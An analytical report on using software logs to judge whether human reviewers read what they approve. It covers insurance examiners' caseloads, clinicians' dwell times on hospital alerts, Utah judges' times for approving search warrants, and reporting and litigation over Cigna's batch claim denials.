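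Comparing reviewers with their colleagues fails when most of them hurry. Suppose the five examiners in another department have median review times of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 12 minutes for 3,000-word files. A manager who relies on the comparison may tell the slowest examiner to speed up, even though she is the only one whose median exceeds the 4.6 minutes needed just to scan the file. Conversely, a manager who flags the fastest tenth of reviewers every month will always flag someone, even in a department where everyone reads every page. An auditor should therefore compare the group with an outside standard, such as reading speed, before comparing its members with each other.

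### Timed expert reviews and time budgets

An auditor can get an outside standard directly by timing experienced reviewers as they carry out the whole procedure on a sample of real cases. Their times include steps that a word count leaves out, such as looking up the policy, comparing two dates and writing down the reasons for the decision. The sample should include short and long files, and some should contain known errors so that the auditor can discard the times of reviewers who missed them.

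If the experts work in the ordinary software, their reviews also show how much time the log fails to record. Suppose an observer times an expert's full review at 12 minutes, but the log records only 9 minutes of active time. The auditor should compare other reviewers' active time with 9 minutes, because a standard of 12 would make a reviewer who worked just like the expert look three minutes short.

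People may work differently when someone is timing them. In an experiment that Brysbaert describes, students who read a textbook chapter in a laboratory took 34 minutes, while those who read it at home reported taking 69 minutes and understood it equally well. An expert under observation may finish sooner than she would with the usual interruptions, or she may slow down to look careful. Two or three experts will also take different amounts of time. The shortest time in which an expert caught the known errors is a reasonable minimum, but the middle of the range is a better guide to how much time to allow.

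Some procedures already set a time budget, such as 20 minutes per file, which helps because reviewers know the standard in advance. But an auditor should find out where the number came from. A manager with one examiner and 40 files a day may have divided eight hours by 40 to get 12 minutes. That is the time the staffing allows for each file, so comparing the log with it shows only whether the examiner kept up.

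### Whether the working day is long enough

Before judging any individual, the auditor should check whether the required reviews fit into the time that the employer pays for:

required hours = minutes per case × number of cases ÷ 60

This check uses the number of cases from the log and the paid hours from the payroll, so it doesn't depend on cutoffs or on when a reviewer opened each file. The table shows the check for one examiner with an eight-hour day and files of 3,000 words.

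| Files per day | Hours to read them at 238 words per minute | Hours to scan them at 650 words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 12.6 | 4.6 |
| 300 | 63 | 23.1 |

The examiner could not even scan 300 files in a day. If she did nothing but read for eight hours, she would finish 38 files, or 48 at the fast end of the normal range. If the log shows 300 approvals that day, she must have approved about 250 or more without reading them in full. The US Army's mandatory training failed the same kind of check.

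With 60 files the result is less clear, because she could scan everything but read less than two-thirds of it. Whether anyone could follow the rule then depends on what it requires. A reviewer may have time to check that each form is complete, but not to consider the medical evidence in every file.

An examiner may not have time for thirty files, even though 6.3 hours of reading fit within eight paid hours, because those hours also include meetings, training and phone calls. If these take two hours, only six remain for both reading the files and writing reasons. A fair check should subtract such duties first. It should also use the average file length instead of the median, since a few very long files can take up much of the week, and cover at least a month, so that one busy day doesn't determine the result.

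If the work fits easily into the workday and one examiner's times are still far below the minimum, an auditor has good reason to ask her about them. If it doesn't fit, reprimanding or replacing her won't help, because any examiner would have the same 300 files and eight hours. The employer would need about eight examiners to read every file. Alternatively, it could require a full reading only for the claims where a mistake would do the most harm, and stop asking examiners to sign that they have read the rest.

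## Seconds spent on hospital alerts

In hospital software, a required review often covers only a sentence or two, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Many of these warnings are interruptive alerts, which block the screen until the clinician responds. The log records when the alert appeared and when the clinician closed it, so an analyst can calculate the time between the two, called the dwell time, without choosing an inactivity cutoff.

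### How quickly clinicians close alerts

*Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced the measure and showed that it could be calculated from old log files. Over three years, 25,965 drug-interaction alerts stayed open for a median of 8 seconds, with a range of 1 to 4,913 seconds. The longest was open for almost 82 minutes, and the prescriber was presumably doing something else for most of that time. The ten most frequent alerts had shorter dwell times than alerts that appeared only once. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the medians as 7 and 11 seconds.

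Clinicians closed other kinds of alert even faster. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) covers 1.2 million alerts shown to 3,796 clinicians at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. It excludes alerts that stayed open for more than ten minutes and drug-interaction alerts, which the software could not time accurately. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under 3 seconds.

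The median clinician spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts and 28 seconds on outpatient ones. The 5% of clinicians who saw the most alerts averaged only 13 minutes. Elias and colleagues infer that clinicians who complain about alerts probably mind the interruptions more than the lost time.

Whether three seconds is too short depends on the alert. At the average reading speed of 238 words per minute, a clinician can read about 12 words in that time. One Duke alert, a seven-word reminder to offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes, takes less than two seconds to read. Another, a warning against a contrast dye for patients with poor kidney function, had 14 words and a laboratory value and takes about four seconds.

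Alerts about patient safety had a median dwell time of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the rest. Clinicians may have taken them more seriously, but these alerts were also rarer and more likely to require a typed reply or a changed order. Inpatient alerts that a clinician could accept with one click stayed open for a median of 2.2 seconds, compared with 7.1 for those that required typing or a menu choice. Some of the extra time was spent typing, so an auditor should compare only alerts that require the same kind of response.

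### A catheter alert in Singapore

Most studies of dwell time combine many alerts, often ones that clinicians have already seen for years. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, avoided both problems by following one new alert from the day a Singapore hospital campus introduced it. The alert warned that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert. The first two responses stopped the alert, but after a dismissal it came back the next time a doctor opened the record.

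Between March 2017 and December 2018, 1,152 doctors saw the alert 66,049 times, for 1,874 patients. They dismissed it 91.2% of the time, with 72.5% of all alerts dismissed in under 3 seconds and 13.2% in under one second. The guideline quoted in the alert has 18 words, which take about 4.5 seconds to read at an average speed and 1.7 seconds to scan. Nobody could have read it in under a second, but a doctor who had seen it the day before didn't need to read it again.

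Doctors also became faster with repetition, with the average handling time falling from 5.90 seconds at the first exposure to 2.43 at the 60th. There were only about 57 alerts per doctor, so many doctors never reached a 60th exposure. Those who did may have been quicker from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether dismissing the alert had become a habit. They gave each doctor a habit strength between 0 and 1 and updated it after every alert:

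new habit strength = old habit strength + learning rate × (action − old habit strength)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 if she responds otherwise. Every doctor's habit strength starts at 0 because nobody had seen this alert before. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first dismissal raises it to 0.1. The second adds a tenth of the remaining 0.9, which brings it to 0.19, and the third brings it to 0.271. If she then orders a catheter removed, her habit strength falls by a tenth, to about 0.244.

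No one knows the true learning rate, so Wang and colleagues tried three. The table shows the habit strength of a doctor who dismisses every alert.

| Dismissals in a row | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With all three rates, doctors with higher habit strength were more likely to dismiss the next alert. An increase of one standard deviation in habit strength, a typical difference between scores, was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissal. For a doctor who would otherwise dismiss 91% of alerts, this means dismissing 94% or 95%. This was true of doctors of every rank, from interns to senior specialists.

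### Habit or judgement

Wang and colleagues say their study shows an association but does not establish that habit caused the dismissals. The formula uses only a doctor's past responses, so habit strength summarizes how often she has dismissed the alert, with more weight on recent occasions. Anything that leads her to keep dismissing it will raise the score and also make the next dismissal more likely. For example, a patient may need the catheter for weeks, or the decision may belong to a colleague.

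The analysis compared each doctor with herself at other times, which removes stable differences between doctors, such as general impatience. It also adjusted for the patient's age, length of stay and number of diagnoses, but not for whether the patient still needed the catheter. It could not fully adjust for fatigue from the other alerts that doctors saw.

The number of repeat alerts does favour habit as an explanation. A doctor who had decided that the catheter should stay could have stopped the alert by giving a reason, yet doctors received it an average of eight times for the same patient. If giving a reason takes about seven seconds, as menu choices did at Duke, it takes no longer than dismissing the alert three times. Many doctors may never have worked this out, though some may have been unwilling to answer for a colleague's patient.

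An experiment can separate the effect of repeated alerts from the effect of patients' differing needs. Baysari and colleagues had 127 students who had never prescribed electronically place 60 medication orders in a training system. Alerts appeared for 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the student's group. All the students then placed the same 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts. The group that had seen the fewest alerts kept them open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds in the middle group and 10.2 seconds in the group that had seen the most.

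This is better evidence that repetition itself shortens dwell time, because the groups faced identical alerts at the end. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether most of the earlier alerts had been relevant. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students could not tell how reliable the alerts were, because nobody told them whether their responses were correct. They could see, however, that overriding an alert let them continue the task. The faster groups were not significantly less accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that responding faster did any harm. Students told to hurry may also behave differently from doctors with real patients.

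### When overriding an alert is correct

Researchers have to look at patients' records to find out whether clinicians were right to override alerts. Karen Nanji led one such study, published online in 2017, at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, according to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. The researchers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but the share varied greatly by type of alert. It was only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidneys, and 26.4% for those that did so because of age.

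Other studies also found large differences between types of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care, in a setting that had already removed unimportant warnings. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. In that study, only 29.4% of 289 overrides were judged appropriate.

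The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the quality of review. Clinicians overrode 78.2% of the kidney alerts in the outpatient study, only slightly more than the 73.3% at Nanji's hospital. If the sampled overrides were typical, clinicians inappropriately overrode about 55 of every 100 kidney alerts in the outpatient study, compared with about 29 of every 100 alerts at Nanji's hospital.

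A correct override doesn't prove that the clinician read the alert, just as approving a sound claim doesn't prove that the examiner read the file. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts about 20 drugs and found only 7.3% clinically relevant, so closing them all unread would usually have been right. The study chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so most alerts are probably more useful than these.

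Clinicians' explanations can help identify poor alerts. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that many of the reasons offered to clinicians stated that the alert was inaccurate. Other reasons left the matter to somebody else, although other users often couldn't see those reasons. An override can also follow careful thought. Baysari and colleagues cite an observational study in which prescribers overrode alerts but then discussed the information with their patients, which the log would not show.

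### How researchers define alert fatigue

Many researchers attribute quick dismissals to alert fatigue, but few say how to recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, define it as dismissing alerts because there are too many of them or because they are irrelevant. They examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a definition that a researcher could apply to data, and that review used the number of alerts as a substitute for fatigue. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and two reported response times.

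Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. For example, doctors would show fatigue if they responded appropriately to 80% of a new alert's appearances in its first three months and to 60% for the rest of the year, while the patients and the workload stayed much the same. If dwell time falls but the rate stays at 80%, the doctors have probably just learned to recognise the alert.

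These cases look the same in most logs. At Duke, a new alert about high blood pressure had a median dwell time of 10 seconds in its first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. Elias and colleagues did not measure whether the responses got worse, so either fatigue or practice could explain the fall. The same applies to the catheter alert. The proposed measure is also untested. It needs a baseline from before the fatigue began, because a hospital whose doctors stopped reading an alert years ago might find no decline.

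The right remedy depends on why clinicians override alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would suggest fatigue, and the hospital should then make its alerts more specific. If clinicians wrongly override one type much more than others, they may be misjudging that risk. The hospital might then do better to explain the danger more clearly, since removing alerts could deprive patients of warnings they need.

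### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

If excessive alerts make clinicians careless, removing the least useful ones should improve responses to the rest. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tried this in January 2014 by switching off drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity and keeping the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the share of alerts that clinicians accepted, by erasing the order, rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%.

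Even this small improvement may not reflect greater attention. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of drug-interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the earlier figure combined intermediate and severe alerts. The hospital expected the change to remove about three-quarters of drug-interaction alerts. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the combined rate before the change would have been 2.1%, so the rise could have happened without any change in their behaviour.

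The alerts that the hospital left unchanged are a fairer test of whether clinicians paid more attention once they had fewer interruptions. There is no sign that they did. Acceptance of alerts about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Earlier attempts to reduce alerts had also produced inconsistent results. Five months may be too short to change a habit, and the remaining alerts still had other faults, such as not naming the interacting drugs unless the clinician pressed a button for details.

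Hospitals can also repair alerts one at a time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home, and they overrode it 99% of the time. It appeared when doctors opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so even a conscientious doctor had good reason to close it.

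Some alerts stay in use although almost nobody acts on them. A panel of Mayo experts traced four of the eight most persistent problem alerts to regulatory requirements, including reminders to nurses about planning a patient's discharge. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events, while clinicians wanted it to change treatment or improve patients' health. Nurses overrode the discharge-planning reminders 86% of the time, which clinicians would call a failure, but the hospital may still need to show them.

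## Time from opening to approval: search warrants and insurance claims

A hospital alert opens by itself, but longer documents usually wait in a queue until a reviewer opens them. Utah's courts log when a judge opens an application for a search warrant, so de Figueiredo and colleagues could time the judges' decisions. The American health insurer Cigna also kept figures on how fast its doctors refused claims, but the doctors refused many claims at once with a single click, so it is harder to say how long they spent on each one.

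### How Utah times a warrant review

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. To get a search warrant, an officer must submit a sworn written statement, called an affidavit. A judge then decides whether it establishes probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. The suspect is not there to object, so the judge's review is the main outside check on the officer before the search begins.

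Utah officers apply for warrants through an electronic system called e-Warrants. The officer fills in a template, and the system notifies the judge on call by email, pager or text message. The judge logs on, picks an application from the queue and opens it. The judge can approve it by sending back a mostly prefilled warrant, or deny it, which requires giving a reason. The system records the time of four events to the second.

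| Event | Use in measuring the review |
|---|---|
| The officer submits the affidavit | Approval latency starts |
| The judge first opens it | Open-to-decision time starts |
| The judge approves or denies it, or the officer withdraws it | Both end |
| The officer serves the warrant | None, but it shows how soon the search followed |

The second timestamp, which records the opening, separates the judge's review from the wait in the queue. De Figueiredo and colleagues know of no other state that records it, and Utah's data include it only from March 28, 2017. They obtained the timestamps on appeal after the state agency refused to release them.

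When a log lacks opening times, an auditor can sometimes use the gaps between one judge's decisions. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a search. According to press reports that the study cites, the judge who approved that search signed five search warrants within twelve minutes. That leaves two or three minutes for each, unless the judge had read some of them beforehand.

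In Utah, open-to-decision time also includes any time the judge spends changing the warrant, so it normally overstates reading time. But it could understate reading time if the software logged a judge out in the middle of a review, as some judges reported, and restarted the clock when the judge logged back in. De Figueiredo and colleagues searched the data for restarts and found none, but they admit that the version they received would probably not show them.

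### Three minutes for a typical warrant

The data cover 33,465 reviews by nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The last column of the table leaves out 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took less than | Median | Average without extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
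| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% of applications on the first submission and 98% in the end. These rates don't prove rubber-stamping, since officers know the standard and have good reason to meet it. The denials show that judges read at least some affidavits closely enough to reject them.

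Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, although De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that in theory they should be quicker. A judge can stop reading once one necessary element is missing, but has to find every element before approving. They infer that judges expect to approve, and do so quickly if everything looks normal. Part of the difference may be the time it takes to write a reason for a denial. Hospital alerts that required typing also stayed open longer.

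Judges reviewed warrants quickly even before applications were electronic. In a study published in 1985, Van Duizend and other researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes and 12 seconds. These times are not strictly comparable with Utah's because the hearings were in person and the judge could question the officer. If judges took more care because someone was watching, their usual reviews were even shorter.

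The number of warrants doesn't seem to explain the speed either. The busiest district, which includes Salt Lake County, had about 15 reviews a day and typically one judge on call. The average approved affidavit had 1,265 words, which take 5.3 minutes to read at the average speed of 238 words per minute. Reading every affidavit in full would have taken about 80 minutes a day. That is a real burden for a judge who also has to decide on bail, arrest warrants and protective orders, sometimes in the middle of the night, but it is possible, unlike reading 300 insurance files in a day.

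### Reading time and the length of affidavits

The median approved affidavit had 979 words. Some of this text is the same in every application, and some describes the officer's training and experience, so de Figueiredo and colleagues also made two shorter counts. The first leaves out the 188 words of the standard form. The second includes only the facts of the case, which they identified with a language model. The table shows how long each version takes to read at 238 words per minute.

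| Text that the judge has to read | Median length in words | Reading time | Compared with the median approval of 2:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole affidavit | 979 | 4:07 | Longer |
| Everything except the standard form | 791 | 3:19 | Longer |
| Only the facts | 465 | 1:57 | Shorter |

The typical approval time is therefore too short for reading the whole affidavit but long enough for reading the facts. A judge doesn't always need to read the whole affidavit, since they can reasonably skip an officer's qualifications after seeing them many times, but they do need to check what the officer wants to search and seize as well as the facts. In one case, an officer had traced an illegal video to an internet subscriber and asked to search everyone who lived at the address. A judge would have to compare that request with the facts to notice that it may be too broad.

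The comparison is also statistically weak because the median length and the median time may come from different cases. Suppose a judge spends five minutes on an affidavit of 300 words, one minute on one of 979 words, and 2 minutes and 50 seconds on one of 3,000 words. Dividing the median length (979 words) by the median time (2:50) gives about 346 words per minute, which is a brisk reading speed. The actual speeds are 60, 979 and 1,059 words per minute, and the judge could not have read the second and third affidavits in full.

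De Figueiredo and colleagues plotted how long each approval took against the length of its affidavit. A substantial share of approvals were too fast for the judge to have read the whole affidavit even at 650 words per minute, the speed of scanning for particular words. They conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved affidavits or did not read them in full.

They also tested whether longer affidavits took longer to approve. The correlation between length and time, which would be 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none, was 0.069. For the facts alone, it was 0.066. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says the weak correlation suggests a "perfunctory reading".

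This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few extreme values can keep this kind of correlation from showing a relationship. Even without the 17 longest reviews, the data include an approval that took 43 hours, presumably because the judge had left the application open. Medians are less sensitive to such cases, so the next table gives them for applications that involved only one type of crime. It leaves out drug crimes because there were only 31 such applications. The last column divides the median length by the median time.

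| Type of crime | Median length in words | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The types with longer affidavits generally took longer, and the speeds stay within a fairly narrow range, although De Figueiredo and colleagues see little connection between length and time here, apart from the short motor vehicle cases. In the study's main regression, which adjusts for the judge, the district, the time and the type of warrant, each extra ten words went with about one extra second. Judges apparently spend more time on longer affidavits, but the extra time corresponds to 600 words per minute, which is closer to scanning than to reading.

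### Four innocent explanations

Judges and lawyers who saw early results suggested several reasons why a short review might be adequate, and de Figueiredo and colleagues tested four of them. They used the shorter word counts to test one reason, that much of the text is unnecessary. For the other three, they recalculated the median without the applications those reasons applied to.

| Approvals included | Median time |
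|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drunk-driving cases | 3:11 |
| Without near-duplicates | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |

Drunk-driving cases are the most plausible explanation for the fast approvals, but leaving them out adds only 21 seconds to the overall median, because they made up about a fifth of approvals. Officers request a blood test on a standard form, and judges have to act fast because the alcohol is disappearing from the suspect's blood. Judges approved these applications in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds.

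Near-duplicates arise when police investigate a group and submit affidavits that differ only in the suspect's name or the address. A judge who has read the first can reasonably read the others quickly. To find such cases, de Figueiredo and colleagues compared every approved affidavit with every other. They scored each pair by dividing the number of words the two texts shared by the number of words that appeared in either. They then left out every affidavit that scored 0.9 or more with another, which removed nearly half of the approvals. The median time from opening to approval fell by 12 seconds instead of rising, partly because longer affidavits were more likely to have a near-duplicate.

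This check does not fully resolve the objection, because it removes the first affidavit in each group along with the copies. If a judge spent six minutes on the first and 30 seconds on each of four copies, the check excludes all five reviews, including the careful one. A better check would have kept the first affidavit and added the time spent on the copies to it, since the judge's reading of the first applied to all five.

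Applications that an officer corrects after a denial should also be quicker to review, because the judge may need to check only the correction. But judges approved most applications the first time, so leaving out resubmissions adds only three seconds.

The very fast approvals don't seem to be special cases either. Judges approved 1,863 applications in a minute or less, not counting drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The median length of these applications was 1,008 words, slightly more than the median for all approvals. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of detailed argument for letting police enter a home at night without knocking. Scanning that much text at 650 words per minute takes more than four minutes, so the judge can't have read it in full before approving it unless they had seen it earlier.

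De Figueiredo and colleagues read 40 of these fast approvals and 231 approvals of any length. They expected most to be justified, and in the larger sample they found only a few with little or no basis for probable cause. In one of the fast approvals, a judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for a "rose gold iPhone" without noticing that it did not say whose phone it was. They do not report what share of either sample had serious faults, so their reading doesn't show whether fast approvals were worse than slow ones.

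### Differences between judges

Most judges had a median between two and four minutes, but twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few took only about one minute. In one district, the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. These differences suggest that three minutes is not simply how long a competent judge needs, since judges with similar applications should then take similar times. The study identifies the judges only by number, so readers cannot tell who they were.

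Approval rates also varied among judges in the same district, with some approving nearly every application and others fewer than 80%. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as evidence that the average judge does not just rubber-stamp applications, but that judges who approve everything may treat the review as a formality.

Applications are not assigned to judges at random, even though judges work in shifts. Several officers said they often held an application until a judge they preferred came on duty. If officers save weak applications for lenient judges, the approval rates understate how much more lenient those judges are.

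A judge's background predicts review time. Each extra year as a judge was associated with about 13 seconds less per approval, which could reflect either skill or declining attention. Former criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than other judges, although one might expect them to be more suspicious of the police. They may know where affidavits usually have problems, but the timestamps can't show whether that is why they are faster.

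### The judiciary's 12-minute average

In April 2026 the Utah Judiciary, the state's court system, disputed the study in a statement that KSL NewsRadio quotes in *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026). It said it had pointed out errors in the data almost a year before publication, but that the researchers had decided not to make the corrections it suggested. According to the judiciary's own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

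An average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. If nine of ten reviews take three minutes each and the other stays open for 93 minutes, the average is 12 minutes and the median is three. KSL describes the study's median as an average, which makes the disagreement look larger.

Utah's review times vary widely. The study's average was 22 minutes 45 seconds before de Figueiredo and colleagues removed the 17 longest reviews, and 9 minutes 3 seconds afterwards. The longest review, a denial, lasted 126 days and adds more than five minutes to the average for all 33,465 reviews, though the judge can't have spent all that time reading the affidavit. The judiciary's figure lies between the two averages, so it could come from much the same data with a different rule for extreme cases. It could also come from other years or another definition of review time. The quoted statement doesn't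 define review time or give a median.

The claim about errors in the data is harder to assess, because the quoted statement does not specify them. De Figueiredo and colleagues write that they discussed the data with court administrators and judges dozens of times, looked into the problems people raised, and found no evidence of serious ones. A few errors would hardly affect the median. Three-quarters of the recorded reviews took less than six minutes, so if the true median is six minutes, about a quarter of all reviews must have taken longer than the records show. The judiciary could do most to settle the matter by publishing its own median and the share of reviews that took less than a minute.

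Both sides may also be sincere about what they remember. Judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute, and de Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend on reviews. Doctors similarly overestimated how much time they spent in the record system after hours.

### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were refusing claims without opening the patient's file. Under a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", software compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for particular tests and procedures. A doctor then signed the resulting denials in batches.

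According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 at a time.

The system made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors to review each one.

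Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the company used the system for quick denials and said the figures in the documents counted only denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

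### What an average over batches can show

When a doctor signs 50 denials with one click, the log has one decision time for all of them. An analyst can divide the time for the batch by 50, but the result doesn't measure any single review. If the average is 1.2 seconds, or one minute for the batch, the doctor might have glanced at every line, or spent the whole minute on one unusual claim and ignored the other 49.

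The average does, however, limit how many claims could have had a proper review:

largest possible share of adequate reviews = average time per claim ÷ minimum time for an adequate review

If an adequate review takes at least one minute, at most 2% of the denials (1.2 ÷ 60) could have received one. A larger share would have pushed the average above 1.2 seconds, even if the doctors had spent no time on the other claims. If an adequate review takes at least four minutes, the maximum falls to 0.5%. The calculation assumes that Cigna's figures include all the time the doctors spent on these claims.

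The average is more informative for Cigna than for Utah's courts. A few very long reviews can raise an average and hide many short ones, so the judiciary's 12-minute average is weak evidence of how long a typical warrant review takes. But review times can't be negative, so Cigna's average could not have been as low as 1.2 seconds if many of the reviews had been long.

The number of decisions supports a similar conclusion, even if the company disputes the 1.2-second measurement. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

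Cigna denied these claims on medical grounds, where the patient's circumstances can matter. Its best defence of such speed would be that the codes on a claim contain everything the decision requires. For example, if a plan never pays for a certain test with a certain diagnosis, opening the patient's file could not change the answer. But the doctor's signature would then add little, and it would be more accurate to call the denial automatic. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's results would have difficulty complying with the state's law for employers' plans.

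Nick van Terheyden's case shows that reading a patient's file can change the decision. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. One case can't show how often PxDx was wrong, and appeals would reveal only a few of its errors, because Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal.

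### A dashboard that rewarded speed

Cigna also timed its doctors' work on individual cases. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, describe Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed claims for the company for about 15 years. Nurses could approve payments themselves, but they sent doctors the cases they wanted to deny or were unsure about. Angry Bear's *Click and close*, a blog post that quotes the article, says that Day's managers warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

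According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading More on Cigna's Reviews of Claims*, Day said that a dashboard logged how long doctors took, and that managers used their speed to decide on raises and bonuses. By her account, as summarised on the blog Ethical Psychology (2024), doctors could have as little as four minutes per case. At 238 words per minute, a doctor can read about 950 words in that time, slightly less than the median Utah affidavit, but would have no time left to look up the policy or think about the decision.

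Cigna disputes much of this. It said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors and that the dashboard was inaccurate, but would not say what the errors were. It also said it was "reassessing its use" because the dashboard had caused confusion. Newser's *Whistleblower Calls Out Health Insurer Cigna* reports that Day retired in 2022 after Cigna had put her on a performance improvement plan, and that the company describes her as a "disgruntled" former employee. Her dispute with Cigna is a reason to be cautious about her account of its motives, though the reporters also examined dashboards from January and February 2022.

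If Day's account is right, her managers at Cigna used review times to find doctors who took too long, whereas an auditor would use them to find reviews too short to be thorough. A four-minute review that could help a doctor at her annual appraisal could therefore also count against her in an audit.

### The Kisting-Leung lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that California law required the company to examine each claim individually. In the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, ask the court to let them represent other patients.

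According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd ruled in March 2025 that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits. He allowed them to amend that claim and let other parts of the lawsuit proceed.

InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that three plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. This is a practical limitation of batch figures, because an average of 1.2 seconds may be strong evidence about 300,000 denials but can't show that a particular patient's claim was one of them. To show that, a plaintiff needs the log entries for her own claim.

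The two sides in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* are still collecting evidence. In a joint stipulation dated August 24, 2026, they told the court that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They have also agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both this case and *Snyder*, a similar class action in Connecticut.

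## Which records were opened before sign-off

The reports on Cigna accused its doctors of spending 1.2 seconds on each denial and of refusing claims without opening the patient's file. A reviewer would find it much harder to explain an unopened file than a quick decision, which she can attribute to reading fast or already knowing the case.

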